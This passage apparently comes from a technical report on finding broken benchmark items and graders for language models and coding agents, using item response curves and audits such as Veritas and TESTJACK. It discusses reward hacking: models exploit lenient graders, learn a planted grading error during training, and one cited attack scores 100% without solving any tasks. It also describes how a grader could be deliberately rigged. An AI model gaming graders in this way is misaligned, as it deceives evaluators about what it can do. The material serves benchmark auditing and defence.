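Land and Bikel removed another 1,658 items because every generative model passed them, and they inspected only the failures by hand. A unanimous pass is good evidence that a key is right, unless all the models share the same mistake. If even 1% of these keys were wrong, no ranking could find the roughly 17 defects. About half of all the items Land and Bikel removed before fitting, including those with tied answers, were about safety, where models may have learned the same excessive caution.

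### Mistakes that the models share with the key

A wrong key also escapes detection if strong models have learned it. On the earlier four-option item with a wrong key, a weak model at θ = −2 passes 25% of the time and a strong one at θ = 1 passes 3% of the time. Now suppose that some of the strong models have memorised the key and always pass. If they make up 23% of the strong models, the strong group's pass rate rises to

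0.23 + 0.77 × 0.03 = 25%,

and the curve between the two groups is flat. If the share is any larger, the curve rises and the item looks sound. For a two-option item, where the pass rates are 49% and 6%, the share would have to be about 46%.

The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged preference labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It also ranks high on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks with many flagged items, so part of its score may come from reproducing wrong labels.

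One such model among 114 hardly affects any curve. But if many developers trained on the same public preference data, each new model would agree with more of the wrong labels, and a maintainer who refitted the curves with the latest models would see the flags disappear even though no one had corrected the items.

Land and Bikel suggest inspecting a model's training data when the model agrees unusually often with flagged labels. A maintainer could also leave such a model out of the panel. Neither step proves that the model saw the labels, since it may have learned the same preferences as the people or programs that wrote them.

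If a question has a numerical answer, changing the numbers tests more directly whether a model memorised the key, because a model that did will fail the new version and one that can solve the problem will pass. But the maintainer needs a correct key for the new version, and a model that didn't memorise the key but shares its writer's misconception will make the same mistake with the new numbers.

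## Coding tasks and reinforcement learning environments

The grader for a coding task or environment is usually a program that runs tests on the agent's code, a check that compares the final state of a database or file system with the expected one, or a language model that reads the result. There is rarely an answer key that someone could mistype. The results table still contains passes and fails, so a maintainer can compute every statistic from the earlier sections, but that doesn't establish how often the resulting flags would be right.

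None of the item response studies and defect audits described below measured the item response curves that defects in coding tasks produce. Claims about those curves are inferences from the algebra of grading errors, although there is direct evidence about which defects coding tasks have. The closest evidence about the curves comes from Land and Bikel, whose data included programming items. Those items ask a model to choose the better of two finished programs, so a wrong label acts like a wrong answer key.

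### Two item response models of coding agents

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 134 submissions on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. They left out 32 tasks on which every submission had the same result and fitted the other 468. They estimated discrimination but only allowed values between 0.1 and 4, so a reversed task could at worst look nearly flat.

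They wanted to know whether the leaderboard can rank the best systems, but their counts also point to some suspicious tasks. None of the top ten systems solved 51 of the 500 tasks. On 32 tasks, every submission got the same result. The weakest submission solved only two tasks in total, so at least 30 of those 32 are tasks that nobody solved. That leaves 19 to 21 tasks that the whole top ten failed and at least one weaker submission passed. A reviewer could start with these, though with 124 weaker submissions, some of the passes may be due to luck or lenient tests.

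Liu and colleagues argue that defects do not explain most of the 51 failures. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. They estimated more than an hour for 33% of the 51 tasks and under 15 minutes for 14%. Of the 285 tasks that all top ten systems solved, they estimated under 15 minutes for 49%. This suggests that the unsolved tasks tend to be harder. But about seven of them (14% of 51) looked quick to a person, and a hidden requirement in the tests could explain why no top system solved those.

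*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rasch model to four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (which tests work in a computer terminal) and GSO (which tests making software faster). The paper aims to predict whether an agent will solve a task that no agent has tried yet. All curves in a Rasch model have the same slope, so this fit has no discrimination values to rank. A maintainer could still compare the predictions with the results and check, for example, any task that most strong agents fail even though the model gives them an 88% chance of solving it.

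### Agents as test takers

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it uses, a range of 149 tasks. The scores of the top thirty entries differ by at most 44 tasks.

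Ge and colleagues therefore split ability into two parts:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

With θ_model = 1, θ_scaffold = 0.5 and b = 1, the agent passes 62% of the time. With θ_scaffold = −0.5, the same model passes 38% of the time. Using separate terms for the model and the scaffold lets the researchers combine benchmarks that share models or scaffolds but share few complete agents.

The formula assumes that the better of two scaffolds is better with every model, but Liu and colleagues found exceptions. In six of nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds changed significantly with the model, and in some of these the order reversed. A sum of model and scaffold effects explained 98.9% of the variation in scores across 20 combinations. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, that sum has 16 free parameters for 20 scores, so a close fit was almost inevitable.

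A scaffold can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the task's difficulty. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 with several scaffolds. It ran out of time in 46% of attempts with one scaffold, compared with 12% to 13% with three others. If the scaffolds that do best overall are slow on one kind of task, those tasks could look reversed even though their graders are sound. A reviewer should check whether the surprising failures on a flagged task all come from one scaffold.

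The number of submissions overstates the number of independent test takers. Only 61 of the 134 entries in the leaderboard study list a single identifiable model, and those 61 use 30 models and 34 scaffolds. In the *ProbeAgent* experiments, four of the nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or only in scaffold shared at least one specific kind of failure, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs.

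New results are expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At that rate, running the 60 models that Truong and colleagues recommend as a minimum would cost $21,000 to $30,000 for a single attempt at each task. Most maintainers will therefore have to use published results, which were produced on different dates and with different setups.

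Scores also vary between runs. The leaderboard study found five cases where the same scaffold and model appeared more than once. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores in these cases were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. In the last case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some of this variation is chance, and some probably comes from changes to the scaffold between submissions.

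Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents several attempts at each task. Ge and colleagues counted a task as passed if at least half of the attempts succeeded, which makes item curves steeper. With five attempts, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time passes under this rule 32% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time passes 68% of the time. The gap grows from 20 to 37 percentage points. A maintainer looking for defects should keep the number of successful attempts, because a task on which agents of every ability succeed about half the time may have an unstable test.

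### How common defects are

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Researchers working with AI agents that could run the tests judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five software engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the first review and 87% by the second, which future studies of item response flags can use as a baseline. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

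The defects fell into four main groups: tests that require unstated implementation details, prompts that leave out a requirement, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little.

A strong agent can still pass many broken tasks. The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving only the sound ones would give a score of 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have lenient tests. On others, the model may have inferred the missing requirement from nearby code or remembered the original fix from the public repository.

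Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read the task files but not transcripts of attempts. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks that involve acting or using tools.

Those percentages are shares of tasks that the auditor flagged, and some of the flags were probably wrong. To check its accuracy, the researchers compared its reports on Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. In this test, the auditor could also read transcripts. It found 14 of the 21 issues (67% recall), and 14 of its 24 reports matched one of them (58% precision). The true precision is probably higher because the maintainers' list was incomplete. If the same recall and precision held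 for coding tasks in general, false reports and missed issues would largely cancel out, and the share of tasks with major issues would be about 14.1% × 0.58 / 0.67 = 12%.

When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported issues, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Agents must therefore have failed those tasks more often than the rest, which would happen if the graders were too strict or the environments lacked something the tasks needed. The auditor may also have flagged some sound tasks because they were hard.

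Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested graders by running them on solutions whose correctness they had established separately, including the reference solution, an empty attempt and altered versions of the reference. The table shows defects they confirmed this way.

| Benchmark | Grader | Confirmed defect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Mainly compares the final database with the expected one | Accepts a near-miss or an untouched database | 57 of 146 |
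| DeepSWE (software features) | Hand-written tests | Gives full marks to the reference solution with a piece missing | 36 of 106 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | A separate program for each task | Accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one | 27 of 82 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | One language model for all tasks | Changes its verdict on identical input | 72 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final files | Accepts a solution that breaks a requirement | 6 of 33 |
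| TB-Science (research workflows) | Tests on the final files | Accepts a solution that breaks a requirement | 3 of 39 |

The researchers conclude that graders are more often too lenient than too strict. An AI agent read the grader code in Agents' Last Exam and listed suspected defects, and a second agent tried and failed to refute 158 of them. Of these, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One lenient data-processing grader checks totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to, and one strict grader gives no credit for standard syntax. Only 36 of the 158 defects were confirmed by running a counterexample, so the three-to-one ratio is based mostly on unconfirmed defects.

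The evidence from τ²-bench is stronger because the researchers tested both whether the grader accepted wrong solutions and whether it rejected correct ones. On 33 tasks, the grader accepted at least one near-miss, and on 24 it could not distinguish a correct run from inaction using the database. It never rejected a correct solution when the researchers added a harmless step. These variations were mild, so the grader might still reject a more unusual correct solution.

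In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements in the prompt that the attempt might violate, then wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour. Of the 4,487 attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE.

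The number of attempts that fail depends on how strictly one reads the prompt. A simpler version of the audit reused each new test on other attempts at the same task. It rejected 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit confirmed only 49% of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to prompts that don't specify whether the tested behaviour is required.

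An audit's method partly determines which kind of error it finds. An audit that starts from passing attempts can only find leniency, and the same is true of a test that removes a piece of the reference solution and checks whether the grader rejects the result. OpenAI's filter flagged tasks using the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and insufficient tests were the main problem in less than a tenth of the benchmark. These audits all found that defects are common, but they can't determine the ratio of lenient to strict ones.

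### Which defects would show in the curves

The table gives the curve each defect should produce if ability is estimated from a sound set of other tasks. No audit above tested these predictions.

| Defect | Expected curve | Likely result of a search for flat or falling curves |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that no agent can infer | Flat at or near 0% | Found only by checking tasks that everyone fails |
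| Tests demand a detail that strong agents can infer | Rises late | Missed, because the task looks hard |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | Falls if stronger agents follow the prompt more faithfully | Often found |
| Environment lacks a necessary tool | Flat near 0%, or rises late if strong agents find another way | Partly found |
| Tests check too little | Rises from a higher floor | Usually missed |
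| Inaction earns full marks | Flat near 100%, or falls if stronger agents do more that the grader penalises | Found only if it falls |
| Model judge errs at random | Rises less steeply | Found only if errors are frequent |

Strict tests make a curve slope downward only if weaker agents meet the unstated requirement more often than stronger ones. This could happen if the original developer wrote a narrow fix and the tests depend on its details. Weak agents might write a similar fix, while strong agents solve the problem more generally and fail. If the requirement is a specific function name that agents of every ability choose equally rarely, the curve is nearly flat and close to zero.

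Lenient tests are harder to detect because their curves still rise and can become steeper, as the earlier algebra shows. Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 attempts, all of which appear in the results table as ordinary passes.

The rate of random errors is not enough to predict the curves, as the MCP-Atlas judge shows. When it scored the same input twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, or 14.4%. If every task is equally affected, each verdict has about an 8% chance of being wrong, and every curve loses about 16% of its slope, so no task would stand out. If the instability instead comes only from tasks on which either verdict is equally likely, there would be about 144 of them, because two random verdicts differ half the time. Those tasks would have flat curves, and a reviewer could find them.

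The same judge also makes systematic errors. Its instructions allow a numerical error of up to 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Because one judge grades all 500 tasks, a bias against one agent's style would lower that agent's estimated ability without making individual tasks look unusual.

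### Tasks that every agent fails

On the multiple-choice items that every model failed, the answer key was nearly always wrong. For tasks with executable graders, however, failure by every agent doesn't show that the grader is broken. In Huang and colleagues' audit, there were nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions.

This result was almost guaranteed, though, because the researchers admitted an environment to the study only if its reference solution passed and an agent that did nothing failed. Running the reference again mainly confirmed that the verdict was stable. The check can also miss defects, because if the same person or program wrote the reference solution and the expected value, both may contain the same mistake.

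Of 20 randomly chosen environments inspected by hand, one had a wrong expected value and five others had ambiguous format requirements, such as a test for exact spacing that the instructions don't mention. Because the sample is small, the true share of environments with either problem could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. All of these environments had passed the reference check.

The rejected drafts also show how much the check misses. Over 1,451 rounds of building environments, running the reference and an inactive agent eliminated 349 drafts. An AI reviewer then read the instructions and grader for each of the remaining 1,102 and rejected 638 (58%), most often because a shortcut earned the reward without the intended work. These were unfinished drafts by a language model, so the percentage doesn't apply to published benchmarks.

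When every agent fails a task, the results table doesn't show whether the task is hard or has a hidden requirement, but the transcripts sometimes do. The task is probably hard if the agents reach different points and make different mistakes. If many of them finish a plausible solution and then fail the same test, that test may check for a requirement the task doesn't state.

### Outputs that the panel never produces

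The results table depends on the grader only through its verdicts on the panel's outputs. If two graders agree on all of those outputs but disagree on others, they produce identical tables, so no statistic computed from the table, including the curves, correlations and Δℓ, can distinguish them.

Lenient graders can escape detection for this reason. Suppose the grader wrongly rewards a kind of output that appears once in 1,000 attempts. A panel of 100 agents with one attempt each has a 90% chance of never producing it. A training run of 100,000 attempts would produce it about 100 times even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Training also makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the number could grow quickly.

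Someone could deliberately rig a grader in the same way, so that it scores ordinary attempts correctly and gives an undeserved reward only for outputs that a typical panel of agents would not produce. The item's curve would then look like that of a sound item. Adding agents to the panel would help only if some of them produced such outputs.

Results from the panel may also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. A normal panel contains nothing like this attack. If one did, the fit would assign the attack the highest ability, and its passes would make the tasks' curves look sound.

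Some evidence from training suggests that a grader's early error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will affect the model. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted a grading error that rewarded answers containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start of training.

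In another experiment in the survey, however, programming tests that accepted some wrong answers inflated the training reward, but the extent of the false passes did not grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured whether fixed audits understate exploitable false passes during reinforcement learning. They found audits of graders for agents but no training studies.

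Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe one such training run, which used 147 environments. They had audited the environments before launch, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Not all of these fixes concerned grading, and the count is not an error rate, but it shows that the initial audit had missed many problems that appeared once a model was being trained to maximise the reward.

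### Checks beyond the results table

Maintainers can test a grader before any agent attempts the task. The procedure in *Veritas* suggests five requirements:

- the reference solution passes
- an agent that does nothing fails
- a solution with a small but important mistake fails
- a correct solution that differs harmlessly from the reference passes
- repeated runs give the same verdict.

The third requirement tests whether the grader is too lenient, and the fourth tests whether it is too strict. The reference solution alone cannot reveal either problem. Of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, 89 met the requirements that involve correct and incorrect solutions. In DeepSWE, the reference solution did not get full marks on 4 of 113 tasks in the researchers' setup, and the verdict changed between runs on another 3. Zhang and colleagues note that passing these checks does not prove that a grader is sound,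 because an agent may produce a solution unlike any the researchers built.

Reading transcripts can catch some of the remaining cases. A reviewer guided by the curves would read failures by strong agents and passes by weak ones. To catch lenient tests, the reviewer also needs to read a sample of passes by strong agents, including on tasks with normal curves. This is slow even for AI reviewers. The full audit by Yao and colleagues cost roughly $26,000 on three benchmarks, or about $9 per passing attempt. A cheaper version cost about $4,000 and found 72% of the faulty passes that the full audit found.

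During training, the maintainer can save copies of the model at intervals, add their results to the table and fit the curves again. The maintainer should estimate ability from separate tasks with trusted graders. If the estimates came from the training reward, a model that exploited a lenient grader would appear to gain ability, and the faulty tasks would have steep, healthy-looking curves. When ability is measured separately, a task is suspicious if its reward rises while ability barely changes. In the experiment with faulty programming tests, the training reward was inflated by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

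Copies of one model are so similar that they can reveal a change over time but provide little evidence about whether an answer is right. No one has measured the precision of flags from refitting the item response model to their results, so someone still has to read the attempts behind each flag. Zarov and colleagues audited their run every one to three days and examined the three best-scoring sessions in each environment, where a model that exploits a lenient grader is most likely to appear.
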